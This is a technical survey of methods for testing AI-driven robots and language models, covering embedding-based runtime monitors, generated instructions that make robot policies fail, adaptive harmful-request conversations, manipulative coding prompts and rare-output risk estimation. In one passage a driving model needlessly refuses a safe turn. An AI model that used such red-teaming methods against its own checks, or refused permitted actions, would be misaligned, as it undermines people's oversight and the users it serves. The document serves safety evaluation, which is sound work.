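Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, try to restore the margin for robots with cameras. The engineer supplies reference images in which a proposition is true, instead of asking a model whether it is true. An encoder turns these images and the current camera image into embeddings. The proposition counts as true if the distance δ from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε, and its robustness is ε − δ. Minimums and maximums then combine these values into the robustness of the whole formula,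 as in signal temporal logic.

In one example, the rule is that a robot's gripper should not be holding an object, and the threshold is a distance of 0.409 from images of an empty gripper. Over four steps, the distance grows from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin falls from 0.082 to 0.035, 0.006 and finally about −0.02, when the gripper closes on the object. A true-or-false label would have given no warning before the last step.

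The threshold can be chosen to give a statistical guarantee. For each recorded demonstration, the engineer notes the largest distance at which the proposition was still true. With 99 demonstrations and a tolerated risk of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these distances. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the monitor will then recognise every image that shows the proposition in a new demonstration from the same distribution. In a simulated driving task, this method raised the share of true cases that the monitor recognised from 83 to 93 percent, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87 to 79 percent. This trade-off is sensible for something the robot must avoid, but for a goal it must reach, the extra false detections would let failed runs pass.

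Kapoor and colleagues report that their method achieved an average F1 score of 0.81 on recordings of real robot arms, against 0.39 for a vision-language model that answered yes or no. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the vision-language model was small, with two billion parameters. In a simulated sorting task, the method scored only 0.59. The method depends on an encoder that places different situations far apart. In one of the five recordings, the phases of the task looked too similar for the monitor to get their order right.

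For the warehouse vehicle, an engineer could try this with "stop if anyone looks worried" by supplying pictures of worried people. The resulting margin would be a distance between embeddings, which nobody could convert into metres or degrees of worry. The approach looks less promising for sentences, because embeddings did not reliably show whether a paraphrase had changed a robot's task.

A tester could also guide a search with the labelling model's confidence, for example a probability of 0.3 that the agent has revealed the address. But this number measures confidence in the label, not how close the agent came to a violation. A search that raises it may find a conversation in which the agent reveals the address, or only one that the model labels wrongly, so a person has to read the results.

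## Searching for instructions that make the system fail

Most of the falsification loop stays the same when the input is a sentence. The simulator runs the system, a monitor scores the trace, and the search stops when it finds a violation. But an optimiser cannot adjust a sentence in small numerical steps, as it can a walking speed. The tester therefore needs another way to produce candidate instructions, and a filter to remove those that no worker would say.

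### Producing sentences and filtering them

The simplest generator is a template. For the warehouse vehicle, it could be "take the [load] to [bay], [manner], [reason]", with 20 loads, 12 bays, 15 manners such as "go easy" and 10 reasons such as "the truck's about to leave", which gives 36,000 sentences. A grammar's rules can nest, so it can also produce chains such as "when you've dropped that off, come back for the drums". The tester knows what each sentence means, because the rules that build it also determine its meaning. But neither method will produce "my foot's under the pallet" unless the tester has already thought of it.

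Templates also restore some of the structure an optimiser needs. *STELLAR*, a testing framework for applications built on language models, describes each text by its style, content and any perturbations, and searches over combinations of these features. An optimiser can then detect that hurried sentences score worse than calm ones, even though it cannot usefully compare two sentences word by word.

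A language model can supply more natural sentences, either by paraphrasing an instruction that already works or by writing new ones. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used the second approach to find instructions that a robot should be able to follow but doesn't. In their notation, π is the robot's policy, *R* is its success on an instruction *c*, and Div measures how varied the set of instructions is:

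```
minimise     R(π, c1) + ... + R(π, cN) − Div(c1, ..., cN)
subject to   every instruction c is feasible
```

Their procedure only approximates this minimum:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "open drawer", and writes five sets of instructions.
2. A program keeps the most varied set, judged by the distances between the sentences' embeddings.
3. The robot tries each instruction in simulation, and a program checks whether it completed the task.
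4. The instructions that failed go into the next prompt as examples, and the procedure repeats.

Feasibility here depends on the picture and the wording of the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) were stricter in *VLATest*. They had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases for each of four tasks, few enough for two of the researchers to check every one.

One entry in Karnik and colleagues' list of the worst instructions they found suggests why instructions should be checked against their tasks. Under the task "push into drawer", the list gives "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", with a success rate of 7.29 percent. A robot that followed this instruction would open the drawer, put nothing in it and fail the task. The entry may just be a mistake in the list, since the paper elsewhere discusses the same sentence as an instruction for opening a drawer. If the entry is correct, the test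 counted a robot as failing even when it did what the instruction said.

### Scoring the motion or scoring the words

Suppose the search gives the warehouse vehicle three instructions in the same scene, with the person walking the same way each time. The language model sets the target speed, and the network π drives the vehicle. The requirement is still that the vehicle never exceeds 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres.

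| Instruction | Tightest moment | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| "Take this to bay four." | *d* = 1.80, *v* = 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Take this to bay four, quick as you can." | *d* = 1.90, *v* = 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "Bay four, and the truck's about to leave." | *d* = 1.80, *v* = 0.70 | −0.20 |

The score depends only on distance and speed, so the monitor doesn't need to process language. The near miss in the second row is a reason to try other ways of expressing haste, although it doesn't indicate which words to use. A monitor can ignore the wording whenever the input is language and the requirement concerns motion. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that is told to circle a table, while a formula in signal temporal logic (STL) requires a minimum distance from the table.

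The filter matters less for a requirement of this kind, because the speed limit applies whatever the instruction says. If the vehicle is given gibberish and passes a person at 0.7 metres per second, it has still broken the limit, and the filter only helps decide whether to fix that violation first. When the test uses a success score, an unsuitable sentence can produce a false counterexample, as the drawer instruction may have done.

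If a requirement is about what the system says, such as never revealing a customer's address, a labelling function has to supply the score, and the search will also find harmless replies that the function mislabels as violations.

Some instructions set a requirement on motion, for example "stay at least 3 metres behind Maria". The trace still shows whether the vehicle complied, but the formula changes with each candidate instruction. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 49 such combinations of a task and a constraint for a simulated robot arm. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, completed the task safely in 14 percent of cases and violated the constraint in 66 percent. In the paper's proposed system, a vision-language model writes an STL formula and a conventional controller then tries to satisfy it. This system completed the task safely in 80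 percent of cases and violated the constraint in 20 percent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the controller works from a list of object positions and SmolVLA has to work from images.

When a tester translates each candidate sentence into a formula, a mistranslation can look like a failure of the robot. The tester can avoid this by using a template to fill in the sentence and the formula together. For example, the number 3 goes into both "stay at least 3 metres behind Maria" and G (distance to Maria ≥ 3).

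### Stress-testing a language-model driver

The model's uncertainty can also guide the search. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) modifies adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, to test language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. At each step, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses one of five actions, such as slowing down or merging left.

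The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes only the text. It can leave out the cars' positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, and add noise to the numbers. It can also shuffle the details, remove worked examples from the prompt, and switch the general instructions between a cautious and an aggressive driving style. These last three choices give only eight ways of writing the prompt. Combined with 30 variations of the sensor data, they make 240 settings.

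For each setting, the model answers five times. One of the scores, action diversity, multiplies together a factor for each of the five actions:

```
D = η × the product, over all actions a, of (1 − share of answers that chose a)
```

The constant η scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If all five answers agree, one factor is zero, so the score is zero. If three answers are to accelerate and two are to slow down, the score is 0.73. The score is 1 when all five answers differ.

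Disagreement is a useful warning, but a model that accelerates into the car ahead five times out of five scores zero for disagreement. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the search that looks for actions with a low reward in the simulator, where a crash carries the largest penalty. Neither version evaluates a temporal-logic formula.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small open models on 20 traffic situations each. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) chose more than two different actions in about 60 percent of the settings, compared with 24 percent for Qwen 3.0 (8 billion). When the search could visit only about a quarter of the settings, the shares were almost the same, at 61 to 63 percent for Llama and 20 percent for Qwen. These figures support their conclusion that a partial search is enough to characterise a model. But 60 settings chosen at random would be expected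 to give the same shares, so by this measure the guidance did not help the search find unstable settings.

That hardly matters in a space of 240 settings, because a tester can try them all for one traffic situation with 1,200 answers. The small size is also a weakness, because none of the settings contains a sentence that the researchers did not plan for. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the phrasing part is "formed by a researcher's imagination".

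### Instruction tests of robot models

The instructions that Karnik and colleagues generated were much harder for robots than the standard ones. On the CALVIN benchmark, a robot model called 3D-Diffuser completed 90 percent of its attempts with the benchmark's own instructions and 53 percent with generated instructions for the same 27 tasks. On RLBench, another benchmark, its success rate fell from 79 to 3 percent. RLBench's own instructions come from templates, and Karnik and colleagues suspect that a robot trained on such uniform sentences generalises badly.

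Instructions written from the bare task name were considerably harder for 3D-Diffuser than rewordings of CALVIN's own instructions. When GPT-4o only reworded those instructions, 3D-Diffuser succeeded 66.9 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to rewordings staying close to the sentences the robot saw in training.

Results for OpenVLA, a larger model with about 7 billion parameters, seem to conflict. Karnik and colleagues had it pick up a drinks can, and its success rate fell from 76 percent with the benchmark's instruction to 30.8 percent with generated ones. In the VLATest experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the same model a picking-up task in 1,000 random scenes, and its success rate was 5.9 percent with the standard instruction and 6.4 percent with paraphrases. They conclude that models containing a large language model cope better with rewording. This task is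 weak evidence for that conclusion, because OpenVLA succeeded so rarely with the standard instruction that paraphrases could not lower its success rate much.

Other models in VLATest did perform worse. The average success of seven models fell by about a third on the picking-up task, but by only 1.7 and 8.3 percent on two others. Small changes to the camera appeared to reduce success more. After Wang and colleagues turned it by up to 5 degrees and moved it by up to 5 centimetres, the models passed only 34 percent of the tests they had passed before. Part of that loss may be chance, since the comparison starts from successful runs only. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that records accumulated safety costs as well as success, also reports that changes to the scene or the image reduce safety far more than ordinary changes in language. A tester with a limited number of simulations should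 therefore not use them all to test wording.

A robot can complete its task dangerously and still get a high success score. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds STL requirements to existing simulated tasks. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, an object the robot is carrying may tilt by at most 15 degrees, and objects that aren't part of the task may move by at most 5 millimetres. Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 percent of their runs broke at least one limit.

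Fan and colleagues also deal with the scale problem, in which a margin in newtons competes with one in degrees. They divide the depth of each violation by a fixed amount for that requirement and cap the result at 1:

```
severity = min( 1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ )
```

For contact force, Δ is 200 newtons. A force of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005, and any force of 400 newtons or more has a severity of 1. Every run within the limits has a severity of zero, so severity can't guide a search that hasn't yet found a violation. To fix this, a tester could keep the division by Δ and remove the cut-off at zero.

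The table shows what each study varied and how it scored the runs.

| Study | What it varied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Prompt format and sensor data | Spread of actions, or simulator reward |
| Karnik and colleagues | Generated instructions | Task success |
| Wang and colleagues (VLATest) | Scenes, lighting, camera, paraphrases | Task success |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA* | Scene, command and image | Task success and accumulated safety cost |
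| Fan and colleagues | Only the benchmarks' own tasks and starting states | STL robustness |

Only the last study uses temporal logic, and it does not change the instructions. According to Fan and colleagues, two other benchmarks, SafeManip and ManiGuard, monitor robots with linear temporal logic on finite traces, but report only whether the robot met the specification, not by what margin.

A tester could combine generated instructions with STL scores without new theory, by running instructions like those of Karnik and colleagues and looking for the ones that give the lowest robustness scores on requirements like those of Fan and colleagues. Instructions that make a robot fail its task would be a reasonable place to start, because 58 percent of failed runs in SafeVLA-Bench also broke a safety limit, compared with 22 percent of successful runs. Harder tasks may account for part of that difference.

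Such a search would need a baseline for each task. When robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke at least one limit. On that task, any successful run would count as a counterexample, whatever the wording of the instruction. The tester should first run the ordinary instruction from the same starting state, then look for sentences that lower the robustness clearly below that baseline.

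### A search that finds no failure

If a search gives the warehouse vehicle 2,000 instructions and none makes it break the speed limit, that is weak evidence that the vehicle is safe whatever people say to it. Such evidence was already weak for numerical inputs, where FReaK found a failure in the steam condenser that other tools had missed. It is weaker still for sentences, because we can infer little from a safe run about a sentence that differs by one word.

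The result also depends on what kind of instructions the generator tends to produce. A language model asked for hurried instructions may write complete, polite sentences, whereas a worker in a hurry may shout only part of a sentence. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a robot can fail, because it relies on model-generated instructions.

The tester also cannot use the zero-failure bound, because the search chose later sentences in response to earlier scores. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that when an adaptive search does find failures, their share of the tests does not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

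A robot can also pass this search by ignoring language, as the ACT policy seemed to do in the paraphrase tests described earlier. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket, then replaced the instruction with "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements. When they swapped the bottle for a can of soup, it picked up the soup. They conclude that the models they tested had largely memorised movements from training. They also mention severe sensitivity to paraphrase, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. Watts and Cui summarise the language results as showing that accuracy holds up under both paraphrased and nonsense instructions.

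Ignoring the words is a fault if the requirement is that the robot fetch what people ask for. For the warehouse speed limit, though, π would ideally slow down near people whatever the target speed. Testing 2,000 sentences is a poor way to show that it does. The tester could instead leave out the language model, feed π target speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second in small steps, and search over those speeds together with the person's movements.

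### What coverage could mean

To conclude more from an unsuccessful search, the tester would have to show that the sentences tried covered the possible instructions. For a template, the obvious measure of coverage is the share of combinations tried. Running all 36,000 warehouse sentences once would be feasible. The VLATest experiments took over 580 hours of processor time for 78,604 runs, or about 27 seconds each, and at that speed the whole template would take 11 days on one graphics processor. Testing every pair of choices, such as every load with every manner, takes only a few hundred sentences. This would reveal any failure caused by two choices together, provided the failure occurs in the scene tested.

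In either case, the tester has covered the template but not the range of things workers say. The 240 settings of Chakraborty and colleagues have the same limit, since their search could reach 100 percent coverage without ever giving the model a misspelled instruction.

A tester could avoid depending on a template by defining variety as how widely the sentences spread through an embedding space, but Karnik and colleagues' results are evidence against this definition. The robot's success rate was 53 percent on their generated instructions and 90 percent on the benchmark's own, yet the two sets were about equally varied by two embedding measures. A measure of shared words and phrases did distinguish them. The researchers consider the embedding result natural, since all the sentences for a task mean the same thing. If so, embeddings capture differences in meaning and miss many of the differences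 in wording that made the robot fail.

A tester can also divide the instructions into cells by features of interest and keep the worst run found in each. Quality-diversity search works this way, and *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies it to robot models. For the warehouse vehicle, five degrees of urgency and eight kinds of errand would give 40 cells. A tester might report that the search filled all 40 and found violations in seven, all for urgent instructions. Such a report is more informative than a count of failures, and keeping one run per cell stops the search from returning 300 versions of the failure that is easiest to find.

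An empty cell shows where nobody has looked. A filled cell without a violation is harder to interpret, because it may contain a worse sentence than any the search found. Kelly and colleagues saw models reliably answer three of four closely related questions and fail the other, and a search could easily miss a failure like that within a cell. Coverage over instructions can therefore guide the next tests, but it does not support claims about sentences nobody tried.

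### From one failing sentence to a recurring failure

A counterexample is useful however few of the possible instructions the search has covered. If "Bay four, and the truck's about to leave" makes the vehicle pass a person at 0.7 metres per second, the engineer has a failure to fix, even if nobody knows how many other instructions would cause it. The failure also refutes any claim that the vehicle keeps to the speed limit whatever people say, a claim that no number of safe runs could establish.

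To find out what the sentence contributed to a failure, the engineer needs to repeat the run, in case the model's answers vary, and then replay the same scene with an ordinary instruction. Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in the sentences that defeated OpenVLA. For example, it succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". However, they generated the instructions separately for each position of the can, and OpenVLA failed in about a quarter of the positions even with the standard instruction. Some of the failures may therefore have had nothing to do with the wording.

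*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, a single input with a wrong result, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. The sentence about the truck is a failure case. The corresponding mode might be that the language model raises the target speed whenever someone mentions a deadline. Blocking that one sentence fixes almost nothing, but an engineer who knows the mode may be able to correct it by changing the training data or the prompt.

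Their tool, ProbeLLM, divides its effort between two kinds of search. One looks for questions on subjects it hasn't yet tried, and the other makes small changes to questions it has already tried. The aim is to find many modes with enough examples of each, which Huang and colleagues express as a sum:

```
U = min(n1, m) + min(n2, m) + ... + min(nK, m)
```

*K* is the number of modes, *n* is the number of failures found for each mode, and *m* is the most that can count from any one mode. If *m* is three, 50 rewordings of one failure count as 3, and single examples of five different failures count as 5.

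ProbeLLM then groups the failures using embeddings of both the question and the error, so two questions about the same subject can be in different groups if the model went wrong in different ways. A language model describes each group from a few typical failures, some at the edge of the group, and the nearest questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help to show where the pattern stops. For the warehouse vehicle, they might include "Bay four, the truck leaves tomorrow", which mentions a deadline without causing a violation.

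The tool uses only questions whose answers it can verify, so that an ambiguous question isn't counted as a failure. A speed limit suits this approach well, because the trace of each run shows whether the vehicle exceeded it. The description of a failure mode is still a hypothesis, which the engineer can test by writing new sentences about deadlines and predicting which ones will make the vehicle exceed the limit.

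Instructions that make one model fail can also be useful for testing its replacement. Karnik and colleagues chose their CALVIN instructions only by their effect on 3D-Diffuser, yet many also caused failures in GR-1, a different robot model trained on a large set of videos. A warehouse operator can save every instruction that caused a failure, along with its scene, and rerun them all whenever the language model changes.

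## Probability bounds over a stated distribution of prompts

A warehouse operator who saves every failing instruction still doesn't know how often the vehicle fails. Statistical model checking can estimate that rate for spoken instructions much as it does for walking speeds, because the calculation depends only on how many runs violate the specification. The tester writes a program that generates prompts, draws independent samples from it, judges each run and reports the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. The program is the hard part, since the result covers only the sentences it can generate, at the frequencies with which it generates them.

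### A program that writes the prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues built Lumos, a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program starts with a graph whose nodes hold text and whose edges join related pieces. It picks connected nodes at random, with weights the tester chooses, and puts their text into a template. In a medical example, the program picks a drug, a disease that the drug treats and a disease that makes the drug dangerous. The model must then name the drug that treats the first disease and is dangerous for patients with the second. The graph already contains the answer, so ordinary software can mark the response.

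Their driving specification does the same with pictures. Simplified, the program for braking in the rain is:

```
estimate from 200 samples, at 95% confidence, with Clopper-Pearson:
    obstacle := draw from {barrier, empty road}
    image    := Scenic(car, obstacle ahead, hard rain)
    answer   := model(image, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?")
    correct  := "yes" if obstacle is a barrier, otherwise "no"
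    record whether answer = correct
```

Scenic, the scene language from the aircraft tests, turns the chosen items into a concrete scene for a driving simulator. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small open models. These are the 95 percent intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

| Question | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
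| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

In the rain, Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in 12 of 200 scenes, and Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that it responds safely at most 10 percent of the time. "Safely" overstates what the test measures. The road in these scenes is always clear, so the correct answer is always yes, and the model fails by refusing a turn it could make. One response cited poor visibility. A model that always answered yes would get full marks on this specification, even though it would turn into any obstacle in its way.

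The braking question can expose dangerous errors, such as when Llava's output described the road as clear when a barrier was ahead. But the interval doesn't distinguish missed barriers from needless stops, so a tester who cares about collisions should write a separate specification with a barrier in every scene.

These programs vary only the scene and use the same question, word for word, in all 200 samples. But robot models have gone from near-certain success to near-certain failure when a tester reworded an instruction. To cover free-form speech, the program would also have to draw the wording at random.

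### A conversation as one sample

A conversation is a trace, so the requirement can be temporal. Chaudhary and colleagues show this with a specification from earlier work on harmful requests. Each node of the graph is a question meant to draw out a harmful response, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a path of three different questions and puts them to the model in order, including the conversation so far each time. A judge, a separate program or model, marks each response as safe or harmful.

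The sample counts as a success only if all three responses are safe, which LTL expresses as G *safe* on a trace of three steps. The interval therefore bounds the probability that a conversation contains at least one unsafe response. It applies only to conversations with three responses, because a longer one gives the model more chances to fail.

In another version, the next question depends on the last response. The program moves to a question further from the harmful goal if the model refuses, and to a closer one if it complies. This is compatible with the rule against adaptive testing because the adaptation stays inside one conversation. Each new conversation starts from the same state and uses no results from earlier ones, so the samples remain independent.

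The judge and other tools must therefore keep no memory between samples and must not change while the test runs. A judge that retains the last conversation breaks the first condition, even if each of its verdicts is reasonable.

For the warehouse vehicle, one sample could be a whole shift of twenty instructions. If 3,000 simulated shifts contain no violation, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one shift in a thousand would contain a violation. The 60,000 instructions in those shifts don't count as independent samples because instructions in the same shift share a history.

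### Two sources of chance

A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different responses. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The failure probability then combines two kinds of chance:

```
r(x) = P( the response to prompt x breaks the requirement )
p    = the average of r(x) over prompts x drawn from D
```

Drawing one response to each of many prompts is enough to bound *p*, but very different systems can have the same *p*. For example, *p* is 1 percent both for a vehicle that always fails on certain instructions that make up 1 percent of the total and for a vehicle that fails 1 percent of the time on every instruction. If a worker says "Take this to bay four" fifty times, the first vehicle will fail either every time or never, while the second has a 39 percent chance of failing at least once. Blocking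 the bad instructions would repair only the first vehicle.

In the driving test, the models always chose the most probable token, which removed one source of randomness. Each picture therefore has one fixed answer, and *r*(*x*) is either 0 or 1.

### Bounds for one fixed prompt

For a single prompt, a tester who has the model's token probabilities can do better than sampling. All possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the violating responses would give *r*(*x*) exactly, but the tree is far too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ sequences of 16 tokens.

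A tester can still explore part of it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the violating responses found so far. This sum cannot exceed the true total, so it is a lower bound on *r*(*x*) that needs no confidence level, however the responses were found. The method searches where violations seem likely, guided by the difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless responses. If this guide is poor, the bound is low but still correct.

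In one test of Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful response within a budget of 1,000 tokens, so the exact interval for the probability ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. With the same budget, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 in 10 million. This shows that a harmful response is possible, but the bound is five orders of magnitude below the 5.2 percent upper limit. At a lower temperature, which makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly, the lower bound was about 4 in 10¹⁹. A lower bound that small is correct but has no practical use, and the method cannot show that a prompt is safe.

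Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability from both sides. Their tool always extends the most probable unfinished response, and it keeps a total of the probability it has not yet explored. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's language model answers an instruction with exactly two tokens, a destination and a target speed, and must never set a speed above 1.5 metres per second. After the tool has extended two points in the tree, it might have this record:

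```
response              probability            verdict
bay4, 1.0             0.97 · 0.80 = 0.776    meets the requirement
bay4, 1.5             0.97 · 0.12 = 0.116    meets the requirement
bay4, 2.0             0.97 · 0.05 = 0.049    violates it
bay4, other speeds    0.97 · 0.03 = 0.029    unexplored
other destinations           0.03 = 0.030    unexplored
```

The probability of a violation is between 4.9 and 10.8 percent. The upper bound assumes that everything unexplored is a violation. Each further step can only narrow this range, and the tester can stop at any time.

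Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every sequence above a chosen probability with fewer calls to the model. The work still grows quickly with response length, and their experiments cap responses at 16 or 32 tokens, which is ample for a destination and a speed. The tool needs only a deterministic verdict on each response, so a simulated run with the person's movements fixed could supply the verdict for the vehicle's speed limit. An operator who rents a model without access to its full token probabilities could not use the method.

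Some uncertainty returns when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The bound on the answer is exact once the reasoning is fixed, but the reasoning is itself sampled at random. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten coding prompts and bounded the answer that followed each one. For one model, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some reasoning texts and safe after others.

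### From 300 prompts to a distribution

To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random for each of three tasks. They call a prompt risky if the response has more than a 10 percent chance of violating the requirement. BEAVER labels each prompt as risky, safe or undecided, and the Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the share of prompts in the sampled distribution that it would label risky.

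In a test for insecure code, the method labelled 155 of 300 prompts risky for Llama 3.3 70B, 25 safe and 120 undecided. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of risky prompts is 46 to 57 percent. Each risky prompt violates the requirement more than a tenth of the time, so the lower end of that interval gives an overall violation probability *p* of at least 4.6 percent.

BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower end of this interval also applies to the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end does not. In a test of toxic language, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 undecided, and the reported interval is 14 to 23 percent. Counting every undecided prompt as risky raises the upper end to about 58 percent, so the range for the true share is 14 to 58 percent. Exploring each tree further would narrow that range, but drawing more prompts would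 hardly change it.

The prompts in these tests are attacks. For the coding task, a program combined each of 32 pieces of code with 128 sets of manipulative instructions, giving 4,096 prompts. At the reported speed of about five seconds per prompt, BEAVER could process all of them in under six hours, so sampling would be unnecessary. Neither approach would measure how the model responds to a programmer who asks for the same code politely.

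The bounds also depend on the decoding settings. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos to estimate how often Qwen3-4B avoids revealing private email addresses when given prompts meant to elicit them. Over all possible responses, the bounds averaged 52 to 76 percent. When they instead judged one response per prompt, generated under the model's default settings, the interval was 94 to 99 percent. They attribute the difference to those settings, under which unlikely responses seldom appear. The higher figures are relevant to an operator who fixes the settings, but they offer little assurance to someone who publishes the model's weights, because users can then choose their own settings.

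### Failures rarer than any in the sample

Under the zero-failure bound, 3,000 samples without a failure can't support a claim that the failure rate is much below one in a thousand. Several groups have tried to assess rarer failures without drawing more samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small language models. They chose output tokens that appear on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model more than four billion times on each type of input to find the true probabilities, against which they could check the estimates. The methods could call the model only about 65,000 times.

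One family of methods uses importance sampling, which makes triggering inputs more common and then corrects the estimate for this. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the probability from its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling benefited from test inputs that were random strings with known probabilities. It would lose that advantage in a warehouse, where nobody can calculate how likely a worker is to say a particular sentence.

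Later work on the same task shows the weaknesses more clearly. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never samples an input that triggers them. The leading method of the other family avoids zeros by recombining parts of the internal activity as if they were independent, but tends to overestimate. Their own method applies splitting, the staged technique used for rare failures in simulators, to the internal activity. It has less bias, but depends on a fitted model of what that activity normally looks like. Parulekar and Liu advise choosing an estimator based on which error would do more harm. An estimate of zero is especially misleading, as it was with Part-X in the falsification competition, because readers can easily take it to mean that the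 event never happens.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version and reweight the results. This needs fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails. As with any importance sampling, the estimate will probably be too low if the original model fails in some way that the unsafe version rarely does.

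The most directly useful method for an operator comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure *r*(*x*) for each test prompt, which is informative even if no sampled response was bad, and look at how the largest values grow as the number of prompts increases. In theory, and often in practice, the logarithm of *r* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. Invented figures for the warehouse show how the forecast works:

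| Instructions | Largest expected *r* | −log₁₀ *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 | 3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 | 2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.021 | 1.69 |

The last column shrinks by a quarter at each step. The engineer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 instructions to make the vehicle fail about once in 50 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

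That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it is a forecast rather than a bound, and it holds only if the trend continues beyond the data. Across the settings tested, about a third of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low. A 95 percent upper bound can be too low at most 5 percent of the time, however the system behaves.

It may not continue if, for example, one instruction in 50,000 always makes the vehicle fail and every other instruction is nearly harmless. A test of 1,000 instructions would have a 98 percent chance of missing the bad one, and no calculation on the other instructions could reveal it. The bad instruction would have an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 real instructions. The zero-failure bound still holds in this case, since one in 50,000 is well below three in 1,000.

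The forecasts also passed an easier test than the one an operator faces. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the prompts for a given substance, then split them into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. As the paper acknowledges, both sets came from the same generator, so the 86 percent measures only the error due to scale. The results support using the forecast to decide which models or instructions to test further, but a safety claim still needs the counted runs.

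### When the judge is a language model

Requirements on what a system says usually need a judge, unlike the vehicle's speed limit, and Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often such a judge is wrong. PAC-Bayes is a way of bounding a trained model's error on new examples from its error on the examples it trained on. Normally that is a poor guide, because a model with billions of adjustable weights can fit almost anything. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing safety judge and allow training to change very little. In their smallest example, 80 bits describe the whole change. Only 2⁸⁰ different judges are then possible, and a simple version of the argument divides the permitted 5 percent risk among them:

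```
true error ≤ observed error + √( (80 · ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n) )
```

The added term is 1 percentage point for their largest dataset, which has 300,567 labelled examples, and 19 points for their smallest, which has 792. Their own formula gives a tighter bound. The guarantee was vacuous in every case they tried after ordinary fine-tuning, which changes far more of the model.

On the largest dataset, the guaranteed upper bounds on the five judges' error rates ranged from 16.9 to 22.6 percent. Most of each bound reflects actual mistakes by the judge, so better mathematics would barely lower it. The share of responses that a judge flags can differ from the true share of harmful responses by at most the judge's error rate. If a judge with a bound of 17 percent flags 3 percent of responses, the true share could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. These judges therefore can't support a claim that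 at most one response in a thousand is harmful unless people check their verdicts.

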